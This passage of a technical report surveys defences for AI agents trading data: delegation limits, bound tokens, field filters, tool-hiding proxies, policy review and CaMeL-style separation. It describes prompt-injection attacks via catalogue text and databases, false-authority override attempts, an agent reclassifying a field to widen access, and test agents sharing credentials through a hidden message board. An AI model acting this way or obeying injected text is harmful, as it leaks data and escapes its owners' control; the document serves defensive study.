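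Their example is a certificate of origin, a trade document that records where goods were made. They sort ten of its fields into three classes:

- *Public trade facts:* customs code, country of origin, issue date, certificate number.
- *Commercial quantities:* quantity, gross weight, declared value.
- *Identities:* exporter, consignee (the recipient of the goods), producer.

The agreement lets the first agent read the public facts and the quantities, seven fields in all, for customs clearance. The agent must anonymise the identities and record where the data came from. The owner also sets the maximum authority the first agent can give sub-agents, though it may give them less. Sub-agents may read only the four public fields, for the same purpose and with the same duties. Delegation is limited to one level, so sub-agents cannot appoint sub-agents of their own.

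The decision point permits a helper to check the customs code against the country of origin because that check stays under the ceiling. It refuses a helper that asks for an identity to look up whether the consignee is a risky customer.

The refusal does not demonstrate the ceiling well, though, because the first agent is not allowed to read identities in the clear either, so a rule that sub-agents inherit their parent's limits would have stopped the same request. The ceiling matters for a helper that compares the gross weight with a packing list. The first agent may read the weight, so plain inheritance could let the helper read it too, but the ceiling forbids it.

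The decision point has to know which helper is asking. The design works like this:

1. The consumer's connector issues a key to the first agent.
2. The first agent signs the helper's key, which creates one link in a chain of signatures.
3. The helper presents its key, the chain, a timestamp and the agreement's identifier.
4. The decision point counts the signatures back to the connector to establish the number of hand-overs. It doesn't rely on a number supplied by the helper.
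5. It works out the helper's rights from the current agreement and ceiling.

The credential the helper presents grants no rights by itself, so a copy sent after the agreement ends gives no access if the decision point checks for revocation. However, a thief with the connector's signing key could forge a whole chain.

Lee and Lee designed the ceiling but did not evaluate it. They suggest allowing only public fields and one hand-over by default, then relaxing these limits for each agreement. It is not known how often that default would block a legitimate way of splitting a task, and they have not run the experiment they planned to find out.

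Even a perfect implementation would let the first agent pass a helper data that the helper is not allowed to request. The decision point checks the helper's requests, but it does not check what the first agent writes in the helper's instructions. The first agent, which has permission to read the gross weight, can include it in those instructions, and the helper then receives the weight without making a request that could be refused. Access control only covers requests, so preventing this would require tracking data after it has been received.

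Agents have already relayed information in this way. During the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face, the agents exchanged credentials and techniques through a message board they had built inside a software package server. According to Lee and Lee, the agents could do this without exploiting a vulnerability because they already had credentials for installing packages, which were enough.

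A gateway between the agents could compare each outgoing message with the receiver's ceiling. It would catch a weight in a named field more easily than one written into a sentence or implied. Until such a gateway exists, the operator should assume that anything the distributor's first agent can read may reach all its helpers. If that is unacceptable for a field, the first agent should not receive that field.

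### Short-lived tokens bound to their sender

An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it, like a cinema ticket. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. A sender-bound token also requires proof that the sender holds a particular private key, so a copy of the token alone is useless.

Athanasopoulou, Fotiou and Chatzopoulos (2026), in *Interacting with IoT Data Spaces Using LLMs and the Model Context Protocol*, built this idea into a system for a smart city. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as the temperature in a particular building. A language model answers it through an MCP server in front of a context broker. The server offers one tool that lists types of device and one that reads their values, and neither can change anything. The binding uses an OAuth extension called DPoP:

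1. The user logs in, and the login server issues a token containing the user's permissions and a public key. The matching private key stays in the user's application.
2. For each request, the application signs a fresh proof with the private key. The proof contains the MCP server's address, a short validity period and a unique number.
3. The application sends the question, the token and the proof to the host, the program that runs the model.
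4. When the model calls a tool, the host forwards the token and the proof. The MCP server checks who issued the token and whether it permits the operation. It also checks that the proof is current, addressed to this server and signed with the right key.

Athanasopoulou and colleagues consider an intruder who controls the host but not the application. The intruder can read the token but cannot sign a new proof. The intruder can replay an old proof until it expires, unless the server records the unique numbers of the proofs it has received.

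The paper's argument is a proof sketch, and its prototype implements only part of the design. The prototype's server checks only that a trusted login server issued the token. The design also has a problem with questions that need several tool calls, because the application supplies only one proof per question. The hardest questions took up to nine calls on average, depending on the model, and a server that accepted each proof only once would have rejected every call after the first.

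The listed contents of the proof include the server's address but not the query, so an intruder who controls the host while a user is asking a question could attach the fresh proof to a different query and read anything the user is allowed to read. Having the application sign each tool call, including its values, would close both this gap and the previous one. The application would need its own rules for which calls to sign, because otherwise it would sign whatever the host sent.

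The token also carries the user's authority, so this agent has no narrower identity of its own. If the user may read 100 devices, malicious text in the model's input can make the agent query all 100. Athanasopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection remains a challenge, although the server's access checks limit its effect. Binding tokens to a key hinders a thief who copies them, as in the Drift case, but does little against an intruder inside the agent, who can use the genuine key. Short token lifetimes have the same weakness, because an agent that renews its token every ten minutes will renew it for the intruder too.

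### What the accuracy tests measured

The researchers tested the system with 30 questions about 100 simulated devices. The questions ranged from single readings to sums and averages, and a few needed outside knowledge, such as which Greek city had the most buildings. Each question had one correct answer, either a word or a number.

| Configuration | Correct answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29 |
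| GPT-5 mini | 29 |
| GPT-5 nano | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 without the instructions for using the tools | 24 |
| Scripts written in advance by three other AI systems | 25–28 |

The newer models found and combined the right readings, and clear tool instructions mattered even for the best of them. But the sample is small. If the questions were a random sample of what people ask, a score of 29 out of 30 would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 83% to 99%.

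None of the 30 questions tests security. They include no hostile text in a device record, no stolen token and no request for data outside the user's permissions. A model could answer all 30 correctly and still obey a hostile instruction in a technician's note. High accuracy may even make an agent more useful to an intruder, because the agent will also carry out harmful queries correctly.

Read-only access also carries a risk. Athanasopoulou and colleagues found that older versions of their context broker could crash when they received a malformed filter. A deceived agent with read-only access could therefore have stopped the broker for everyone. Read-only tokens need a limit on the number of requests, and the server should reject malformed requests before they reach the broker.

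### A negotiation pilot and its figures

An agent's authority to negotiate is harder to limit than its authority to read data, because negotiating requires it to make choices. In the NEC and EverySense Japan pilot, negotiations took roughly 80 seconds and had a 95% agreement rate, but these results do not show that limits on an agent's negotiating authority would hold.

Those figures may belong to a different trial. NEC (2025) reports the same two numbers for a November 2024 test at an NEC group company, which covered delivery dates and quantities for about 1,300 parts. NEC (2026) also describes the company's pilots as parts procurement. A mix-up seems more likely than two trials producing the same results, so the figures are not well established for data trading.

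In the procurement trial, the AI reached 95% of agreements without help from purchasing staff, and negotiations took 80 seconds instead of several hours or days. This is good evidence that agents can save time when both sides want a deal. But no report of either trial describes a hostile negotiator, so the results don't show whether agents can resist attack. If a dishonest seller tricked the buyer's agent into paying double, the result would still count as an agreement.

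A useful test would give the agent a secret price limit and a list of forbidden terms, and let testers try to get past them. They could hide instructions in an offer, claim false authority or change a term in the last round. Testers should report how often the agent broke a limit and how often it refused a fair deal. Regardless of the results, a program outside the model should enforce the limits. If the distributor has authorised at most €500 a month for temperature data, its connector should reject an agreement at €501 even if the agent has accepted it.

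### Standards for agent identity

Several bodies are working on parts of this problem, but none has finished. The IETF proposals are individual drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire unless renewed.

*Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) requires each agent's authority to be a subset of that held by the previous agent in the chain. The server that carries out the final tool call must be able to verify this without contacting an authorisation server. OAuth's existing token exchange does not meet these requirements, because it can record earlier agents for auditing, but the server considers only the current one.

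Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, proposes a web header that carries the whole chain. Each link must narrow the permissions and cannot outlast the one before it. Suppose the cold-store operator receives this chain:

| Delegation | Permission | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor to agent | Read rooms 1–3 | 18:00 |
| Agent to first helper | Read room 3 | 12:00 |
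| First helper to second helper | Read the temperature in room 3 | 14:00 |

The first helper's authority ends at noon, so it cannot give anyone access that lasts until two o'clock, even if the distributor's original grant would allow it. A server that checks every link will find this error in the last link and reject the chain.

A server that checks a delegation chain without contacting anyone can keep agents working through an outage, but it may not learn that someone has revoked a link. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* identifies this as a gap, since no existing standard cancels a whole chain in under a second. The drafts therefore leave designers with the same choice between availability and fast revocation as the two data space proposals.

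In a February 2026 concept paper, the US standards institute NIST proposed a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. In Europe, the WE BUILD consortium is piloting digital wallets for businesses. Its informal policy paper *Trusted Identities for AI Agents*, also from February, proposes extending the EU's identity and business wallets to agents. A wallet could then prove which person or company an agent represents and what the agent may do, for example buy one model of shoe in size 37 for up to €100. The paper contains no technical design, but it recommends that the EU develop a strategy, that standards bodies set up working groups, and that regulators favour pilots over new rules.

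WE BUILD mentions joining data spaces, connected devices and agents, and warns that "a single compromised agent could trigger large-scale physical harm". Better identification of agents would help investigators trace the compromised one and would keep out impostors. It would not stop the compromised agent, whose credentials would be genuine, so the limits on its authority matter more.

Two companies that want to connect agents now will have to write the missing rules into their own contract. For the cold store, a reasonable starting point would be:

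- one token for reading room 3 and a separate one for changing its set point within the agreed range, each valid for ten minutes
- a private key held by the program that runs the agent, where the model cannot read it
- helpers limited to temperature readings, with no right to appoint further helpers
- a named person at each company who can revoke the agent's access at any hour
- no authority for the agent to sign or extend a data agreement

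## Enforcing data-use rules outside the model

A token that grants access only to room 3's record controls which record the distributor's agent can fetch, but not what the record contains. Suppose that record holds the temperature, the time, the name of the technician on duty and the technician's notes, and the operator's contract requires people to be anonymised before release. Some program has to remove the name, but a standard data space connector has no component that does this.

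### What a connector leaves undone

ODRL gives companies a vocabulary for such duties. *Policy Patterns for Usage Control in Data Spaces* (2023) includes an example policy that limits how much data a consumer may read and requires the consumer to anonymise the data and delete it after a certain date. But ODRL can only describe rules, not enforce them, as *Open Digital Rights Enforcement Framework (ODRE)* (2024) points out, so enforcement depends on the software that reads the policy.

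Eclipse Dataspace Components' *Policy Engine* explains how that software works in the most widely discussed open-source framework. Developers write a small function for each kind of condition, and the function returns true or false. This works for checking whether the consumer has its headquarters in the EU, but a true-or-false result cannot remove a name from a record. Developers must also tie each rule to the stages where it applies, such as negotiation or transfer, and the engine ignores the rule at every other stage. A signed contract can therefore contain a duty that neither connector ever evaluates. A reviewer should ask for the list of rules and the stages each one is tied to.

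Once a transfer is running, a separate monitor can re-evaluate the contract and end the transfer. According to Eclipse Dataspace Components' *Policy Monitor*, the monitor's functions can access only the agreement and the current time, so it can stop a temperature feed when the contract expires but cannot detect that the distributor has lost its membership credential. DS2's enforcement module logs the rules that software cannot enforce, and notifies other components when a rule requires them, or a person, to act.

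*A Survey of Dataspace Connector Implementations* (Dam, Klausner and colleagues, 2023) describes an older connector from the Fraunhofer research institute AISEC that could anonymise, log or block labelled data before it left. Another connector in the survey implemented 9 of the 21 policy classes that IDSA had defined. The lack of an enforcement layer mattered less when the recipient was a conventional application, because its programmers chose which fields to read and the provider could sue its owner. When an agent calls a tool, the whole response usually goes into the model's input, and the model may repeat any part of it.

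### Turning a duty into a filter

In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee carry a duty from the negotiated contract to the point where a tool's result comes back. They use the certificate of origin again, with the exporter, consignee and producer in the class of identities:

1. The two connectors negotiate an agreement. It contains a duty to suppress all fields in the identity class before an agent receives the data.
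2. A compiler, which is an ordinary program, turns the duty into a rule for the certificate-query tool. It looks up the identity class in a table and finds the three field names.
3. The agent calls the tool through a gateway that contains no language model.
4. The tool returns the complete certificate to the gateway.
5. The gateway deletes the three fields. If the agreement also requires a provenance record, the gateway writes one before it releases anything.
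6. The remaining fields go into the model's input.

A duty to delete data after thirty days becomes an expiry date on the stored copy. In the one test with a malformed rule, the gateway refused to release the data. The provider runs the component that carries out the duties, next to its own connector, so the provider does not have to trust a program on the consumer's machines.

Here, "anonymise" means only that the gateway deletes fields. If a small exporter is the only company shipping a certain product from a certain country, the customs code and country of origin may still identify it.

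Lee and Lee also tested whether the rule could come from a contract, using the test installation of Tractus-X, the connector software developed for Catena-X. A duty from the standard vocabulary survived negotiation intact, but the software would not register the one they needed, because the vocabulary has no term for suppressing a class of fields. They added a term with eighteen lines of changes to existing files, a 63-line function and a 35-line schema. The new duty then passed through a real negotiation into both parties' copies of the agreement, and the filter worked as before. The extension is not standard, so two companies that want this protection today would have to agree on the extension themselves. The table that links classes to field names was also a local file in this prototype and did not come from the contract. The gateway will release any field left out of the table.

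### What the filter stopped and what it missed

The first experiment did not use a model. Lee and Lee prepared 150 responses from the certificate tool and set aside 16 difficult ones. Of the rest, 105 contained a protected value. When the duty was stated only in the agent's prompt, the protected value reached the data bound for the model in all 105 cases. The filter kept it out in all 105, deleted no permitted fields, and added about 19 microseconds per call.

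The value is already in the input by the time the model reads the prompt, so the 105 failures do not measure how often models disobey. The result of zero failures in 105 cases is more informative because the compiler had to derive the right rule and the gateway had to handle nested, repeated and reordered fields. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5% on similar cases.

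The next test used nine model configurations behind the same gateway: four Claude models, four OpenAI models and a small Qwen model running locally. Half the requests were ordinary and half were attempts to extract protected data. The table also includes a control that only determines which tools an agent can see.

| | Duty in the prompt | Control over visible tools | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the model's input, ordinary requests | 220 of 220 | 220 of 220 | 0 of 220 |
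| Value in the model's input, hostile requests | 219 of 219 | 219 of 219 | 0 of 219 |
| Value in the final answer, ordinary requests | 5 of 220 | 3 of 220 | 0 of 220 |
| Value in the final answer, hostile requests | 56 of 219 | 54 of 219 | 0 of 219 |
| Ordinary requests answered correctly | 219 of 220 | 219 of 220 | 219 of 220 |

The split in the first two rows was the same for every configuration, but the final answers varied widely. With the duty in the prompt, the local Qwen model produced 47 of the 56 leaks under hostile requests, while three of the nine configurations leaked nothing. A buyer who tested only the answers would have passed those three, although all three had received the protected values, and so had any outside company hosting the model.

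Refusals can also leak protected values. In a separate set of 895 hostile trials, 52 final answers contained a protected value, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted it.

In the 16 difficult cases, the protected value was in free text, an attached scan or a fragment, or a reader could work it out from permitted fields. A simple text search could detect the value in seven of them, and the filter let it through in all seven. The researchers did not score the other nine, so the failure rate for all 16 is unknown. They also do not know how many real trade documents are like these.

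For the cold store, the filter would delete the technician's name from the name field but leave it in a note that reads "Anna reset the compressor". The simplest remedy is to treat the whole note as protected and withhold it, which loses little when the agent only needs a temperature. If the agent needs the notes, a model can screen them. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter for text sent to coding agents that scored 96.5% on its blocking measure, with 3.0% false positives, in a test of 927 prompts. The paper leaves attacks on the filter to future work, so the score is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop someone trying to get a name past it.

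### Hiding the tools an agent may not use

A field filter acts after a permitted call. An organisation also needs to prevent calls that the agent should never make, and many rely on the prompt for this. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested that approach against a proxy, a program that stands between the agent and its MCP tools:

1. The agent asks for the list of tools and presents a signed token that states its role.
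2. The proxy looks up which categories of tool the role allows, such as analytics or payments, and returns only those.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the permission again before it forwards the call.

The repeat check is necessary because hostile text can supply the name of a tool that the agent never saw in its list.

Uppala built a registry of 507 tools and wrote 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a forbidden one. In one, a user claimed to be the chief financial officer and told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. The models saw between 71 and 182 tools at a time. These are the shares of tasks in which they chose a forbidden tool:

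| Model | All tools visible, no rule | All tools visible, permitted ones listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

False claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without a rule and in 22% with one. Llama did worse than Qwen without the list but obeyed it far better, so a model's behaviour without a rule poorly predicts how well it will follow one.

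The percentages probably overstate the problem for current agents, because all three models are small or dated and the test forced them to choose a tool every time. The zero result does not depend on the model, because a model cannot select a tool that is missing from its list, and the proxy would reject the tool's name if the model guessed it. Uppala describes that result as a property of the design, not a measured success rate.

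In a further test, the models could choose not to call any tool. The proxy blocked none of their permitted calls. Compared with showing all tools, hiding some raised Llama's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 73.6% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%. When no permitted tool could satisfy a request, Llama still called one 71% of the time. An agent that cannot find the right tool may call a permitted but wrong one, so permitted tools have to be safe even when the agent has no good reason to call them.

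On a single machine, the proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the tool list. It offers no protection if an intruder steals the key that signs the role tokens, tampers with the tool registry, or gets the agent to delegate to another agent with wider permissions. It also does not filter the content of responses, which is why limiting which tools the agent sees did no better than a prompt in Lee and Lee's experiment. A designer needs to control both which tools the agent sees and what data they return. The distributor's agent should see a temperature query and a set-point command but no dock-door tool, and the temperature query should return only the fields in the contract.

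### Answering questions instead of releasing documents

Neither control is much use for a folder of incident reports, where sensitive details run through ordinary prose. Brinkhege and Menon (2026), in *DAVE*, propose that the provider keep the documents and let a language model answer questions about them. The consumer negotiates a contract through the connectors as usual, but the address it receives leads to a question-answering service. Each question passes through four layers:

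1. *Screening.* The service takes the permitted purpose from the contract and ignores any purpose the user states. It refuses direct requests for forbidden items, such as names or the full text of a report.
2. *Retrieval.* The service has cut the documents into passages and tagged each one, for example as containing personal data. It searches only the passages that the policy allows for this consumer and purpose.
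3. *Instructions.* The prompt tells the model what it must not reveal.
4. *Checking the draft.* Detectors look for names and identifiers in the answer, and a similarity test looks for long copied passages. A second model may also judge the draft. The service can then redact it, ask for a new one or refuse.

An answer complies if the policy permits disclosing every passage that supports it. If this is unclear for a passage, the service treats that passage as forbidden. Brinkhege and Menon call the result "virtual redaction". The provider never edits its documents and can apply different rules to different partners.

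The retrieval layer offers the strongest protection because the model cannot reveal a passage it has not received. But it depends on tags assigned by software that recognises names and other entities, and this software will miss some. Brinkhege and Menon acknowledge that the instructions are only advisory. Checking the draft is hard because the definition of compliance requires the service to know which passages the model relied on, and Lee and Lee object that no existing mechanism can determine this.

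A consumer could also work out a forbidden answer by asking several permitted questions. If the operator will not say which customer's goods spoiled, the consumer might ask which room failed, what type of goods it held and which day they arrived, then match the answers with a public delivery schedule. DAVE's threat model includes this kind of attack, but DAVE is not guaranteed to prevent it.

Most of the protection has been designed but not built. DAVE's working prototype connects the data space to a model that answers questions about PDF files, but it does not yet filter passages by policy or check drafts for leaks, and nobody has measured how often the full system would leak. *Doc-PP* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about documents under disclosure rules, found that leaks increased when a model had to reason across text and images or worked from extracted text. DAVE's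 prototype reads scanned pages, so it would face the same problem. *Doc-PP* also found that separating the reasoning from the check on the answer improved compliance considerably, which supports DAVE's last layer.

Until someone has tested the full pipeline, a provider should use this approach only for documents it could tolerate leaking in part. For other documents, it can extract a few fixed fields by hand and put them behind an ordinary filter.

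### Why an agent should not publish policies

A filter enforces whatever policy the provider has published, so anyone who can change the policy can disable the filter. This matters because writing ODRL is tedious and companies will want agents to do it. *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (2025) describes a system that turns a domain expert's plain instructions into a policy. Lee and Lee examined four systems in which models write policies or the vocabularies behind them. The developers had measured output quality, but none of the systems had a step in which a person's decision or a rule determined whether the output could take effect.

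If the operator's agent drafts a policy for sharing a database of cold-store records, it needs to see column names and sample values. A partner who can write into that database, for example through a delivery comment, can plant an instruction there. If the agent follows the instruction and can also publish the policy, the partner can set the rules for its own access.

Lee and Lee let agents draft policies but never publish them. A person reviews the draft as a list of changes from the current version. If the person agrees, an approval service that no agent can contact issues a single-use approval tied to a fingerprint of that exact draft. The publishing interface requires this approval, which becomes invalid if an agent later changes the text.

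The researchers also tested whether an agent could change its own rights through negotiation. In twelve test negotiations, they tried requests that named nonexistent offers or contained wider terms than the provider had published. The provider always built the agreement from its own stored policy, not from the text of the request. But if the provider had widened the policy since making an offer, a request that quoted the old offer received the new policy. A provider that widens a policy by mistake can therefore give broader rights to partners who have not seen the new offer.

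Separating drafting from publishing closes the direct route, but the agent can still influence the person who reads its draft.

### The relabelled field

The most effective change in Lee and Lee's analysis is the agent's proposal to move the consignee field from the class of identities to the class of public trade facts. The policy text stays the same, and a reviewer could easily mistake the change for a label correction.

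| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Class of the consignee field | Identity | Public trade fact |
| Duty in the policy | Anonymise identities | Anonymise identities |
| Fields the gateway deletes | Exporter, consignee, producer | Exporter, producer |
| Helper agent's request to look up the consignee | Refused | Allowed |

The filter still runs and deletes fields, so nothing looks broken. A change to the file that defines the policy's terms could have a similar effect, since the same words would then mean something else. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design that controls which documents a model can retrieve, notes that a model that assigns labels must likewise be trusted, because wrong labels lead the gate to enforce the wrong policy.

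Lee and Lee generated 90 single edits to the certificate agreement to see which changes a review process would detect. Eighty-four edits changed the policy text, and six changed only a field's class. A program evaluated 344,512 possible requests before and after each edit. Seventy-five edits, including all six reclassifications, gave someone new access or weakened a duty. Moving one identity field to the public class allowed 80 requests that the policy had denied.

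The researchers then ran automatic checks that flag risky edits for closer review. They tried two interpretations of their own criteria, one that followed the wording narrowly and one that covered any relaxation of a rule:

| What the check reads | Interpretation | Reclassifications missed (of 6) | Effective text edits missed (of 69) | Harmless edits flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Narrow | 6 | 33 | 2 |
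| Policy text | Any relaxation | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Policy text and field classes | Narrow | 0 | 33 | 2 |
| Policy text and field classes | Any relaxation | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The policy-text check could not catch the six reclassifications because they are not in the text it reads, but the experiment shows that such edits change real decisions, and by how much. The 33 missed text edits may be the more practical warning. For example, a criterion that looks for a deleted prohibition misses an edit that keeps the prohibition but limits it to one purpose. Small differences in wording determined whether the check caught about half of the dangerous edits or all of them.

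The researchers constructed the edits behind these counts and tested them in their own model of the rules, not in a connector. The tests show that the attack is possible, but not how common it would be. Flagging an edit only sends it to a reviewer, and nobody has measured how often reviewers would recognise a harmful reclassification. The design also requires a central register of field classes, which does not exist yet.

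Besides changing rules, a draft can leak data, because the agent has seen sample values and may copy one into a comment. The submission gateway rejected sensitive values in all five places where the researchers inserted them. When they replaced the spaces within a value with hyphens, it got through in two of the five places.

### How many approvers this takes

A review step works only if reviewers have time to read. Lee and Lee estimate that a central team needs one approver for every 20 to 138 participants in the data space. The team keeps up as long as

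*N* λ [π + (1 − π)*e*] ≤ *K* *C*,

where *N* participants each submit λ drafts per period, π is the share of drafts that publish something for the first time, *e* is the share of the others that the check flags, and *K* approvers can each handle *C* reviews. First publications always get a full review. The estimate assumes 20 reviews per approver and a flagged share of 0.71. At 0.2 drafts per participant, with 5% of them first publications, one approver can serve 20 / (0.2 × 0.725) = 138 participants. At one draft per participant, all of them first publications, the answer is 20.

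The share of drafts flagged is the weakest input. It comes from an earlier set of 380 test drafts, 290 of which were attacks. If 99% of drafts were harmless and 2% of those changed a field's class, only 2.8% of drafts would be flagged under the researchers' own model. With that share and the lower draft rate, the formula gives one approver for about 1,300 participants. Two things would reduce the number of participants each approver could cover. The check that covers any relaxation flags more drafts, though how much review work it adds is unknown. The formula also appears to count one review for each flagged draft, although the design sends each to two people.

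Participants could instead review their own policies and send only changes to field classes and shared vocabulary to the central team. At a middle drafting rate, three central approvers could then handle 5,000 participants if no more than 2% of drafts contained such changes, but only 292 if 34% did, as in the test set. Two companies sharing a cold store would have very little to review. They need a named person to approve every change to a field's class, and a rule that no agent's account can publish.

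### A connector that refuses and a checker that errs

Grunewald and colleagues tested negotiating agents in which a fixed check and a model both judge the same request. The agents completed 89% of the first set of 600 runs correctly. These runs combined five scenarios, four levels of task complexity and three styles of phrasing, with ten repetitions of each combination. The repetition was useful because 23 of the 60 combinations succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Most wrong decisions were refusals of legitimate requests, and in the 120 runs where no offer met the conditions, the agents obtained no data.

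In 330 of the 600 runs in the second set, which tested rules about location, the consumer was not entitled to any data. The connector blocked all 330, but a language model acting as a verification agent wrongly approved three (about 1%).

If the verification agent had been the only safeguard, those three approvals could have become violations. One per cent may also underestimate the rate under attack, since nobody was trying to deceive the checker. It used the same model as the agents it checked, so a text that misled them might well mislead it too. The checker also failed to confirm some runs in which the agents had obtained the right data. Grunewald and colleagues plan to replace its judgement with a deterministic policy engine. A model can still be useful as an extra alarm, but its approval should never trigger the release of data.

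### Instructions hidden in a catalogue

Grunewald and colleagues assumed that providers and consumers were honest. Their system passes catalogue descriptions and policies to the model as text, which they acknowledge opens a channel for prompt injection. A catalogue entry could contain injected instructions, because Eclipse Dataspace Components' *Control Plane* shows a free-text description for each data set, and providers can add their own properties.

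A genuine member of the data space could carry out an attack without stolen credentials by publishing an offer of temperature data with a sentence in the description addressed to any agent that compares offers. The distributor's agent would request the catalogue and read the sentence along with the price and terms. It may then choose the expensive offer, or reveal its budget in a later message. The provider's connector would not prevent this, because its checks only protect the provider's data from unauthorised consumers.

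Grunewald and colleagues recommend encoding catalogue data in a fixed vocabulary and verifying it before a model reads it. For the distributor, an ordinary program could extract the price, region, permitted purpose and end date, discard offers that fall outside the company's limits, and give the model only the values from the remaining offers. The free-text description might still help a person choose between two similar data sets, but an agent that has to read it should not be able to negotiate.

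## Separating the reading of outside text from the power to act

An agent that reads free text in a catalogue should not be able to negotiate, and the same reasoning applies to any agent that reads text written by outsiders. Prompt injection does the most damage when one agent reads untrusted text, holds private data or authority over a sensitive system, and can send information out or make changes. The Gemini assistant that read a stranger's invitation and opened the windows had this combination. So does the distributor's agent, which reads technicians' notes, holds a token for the operator's systems and can change the set point of room 3. A designer can remove one of these abilities or divide the work so that no single part has all of them.

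### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a simple limit. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- *A:* it processes untrustworthy inputs
- *B:* it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- *C:* it can change state or communicate externally

A new session starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

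In Meta's example, an attacker could use a spam message to make an e-mail assistant forward the whole inbox to them. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real data. Without C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

Suppose an agent reads delivery notes and sets a freezer's temperature but sees no confidential data. If B covered only private data, this agent would pass the test, yet it could still thaw the stock. The freezer's compressor therefore has to count as a sensitive system under B. Trusting text because of who sent it is also a weak safeguard in a data space, where hostile text can come from a genuine partner.

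The cold store's agent is hard to supervise because it also works when nobody is on duty, and because a person who has to approve forty set-point changes a night will soon stop reading them. Meta acknowledges both problems and also warns that the rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility:

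| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of several fixed commands and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
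| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text without any tools | Falsify the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Falsify values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model reads the results | Influence the first step, before the removal |

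In the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the planning model can use a value without seeing it. It refers to the value by a name, and ordinary software fills in the value when it runs the tool call.

The best choice is usually the most restrictive pattern that can still do the task. If warehouse staff only want to type commands such as "make room 3 colder", an action selector is enough. Map-reduce suits an agent that checks 200 delivery documents for temperature breaches, because a hostile document can then falsify only the temperature reported for that document.

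### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, combines the dual-LLM and code patterns with labels on every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a manager asks the distributor's agent to e-mail today's delivery problems to the warehouse:

1. A privileged model reads the manager's request but no outside text. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the notes, extracts the problems, looks up the warehouse's address and sends the e-mail.
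2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from the notes, the interpreter calls a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns the information in a structure set by the plan, such as a list of rooms and faults.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value calculated from other values carries their labels too.
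5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the values and allows or refuses the call. It can refuse to send an e-mail to someone who may not read the contents, or to an address that came from a note.

A hostile note cannot add a step to this plan, because the model that reads the note has no tools and the model that writes the plan never reads the note. The note can still change the data used in the plan, so labels are needed. If the plan took the address from the note, an attacker could supply their own address and receive the e-mail without altering any step.

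*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, confirms that separating the models is not enough. In one example, the quarantined model quotes confidential notes in a reply, and the plan sends it. Adding labels makes the interpreter block the message. An attacker who sees the contents of the refused request can still learn something about the notes, but seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. Error messages to partners should therefore leave out the request's contents.

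### When one agent instructs another

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL does not secure the whole group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrator instructed a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted a hostile instruction in the database, and the notification agent also e-mailed the summary to an outside address.

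The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans exactly, but the orchestrator put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request. The researchers call this "boundary laundering".

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planner receives only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. The data travels as named variables that keep their labels. If the distributor's agent worked this way, it could send a helper the instruction "report the attached temperature" without exposing the helper's planner to any outside text.

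Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the results measure only the separation of planning from reading. Each cell gives the result with no CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL:

| Model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
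| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% → 0% | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0% → 0% | 69.1% → 53.6% → 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% → 0% | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% → 0% | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% |
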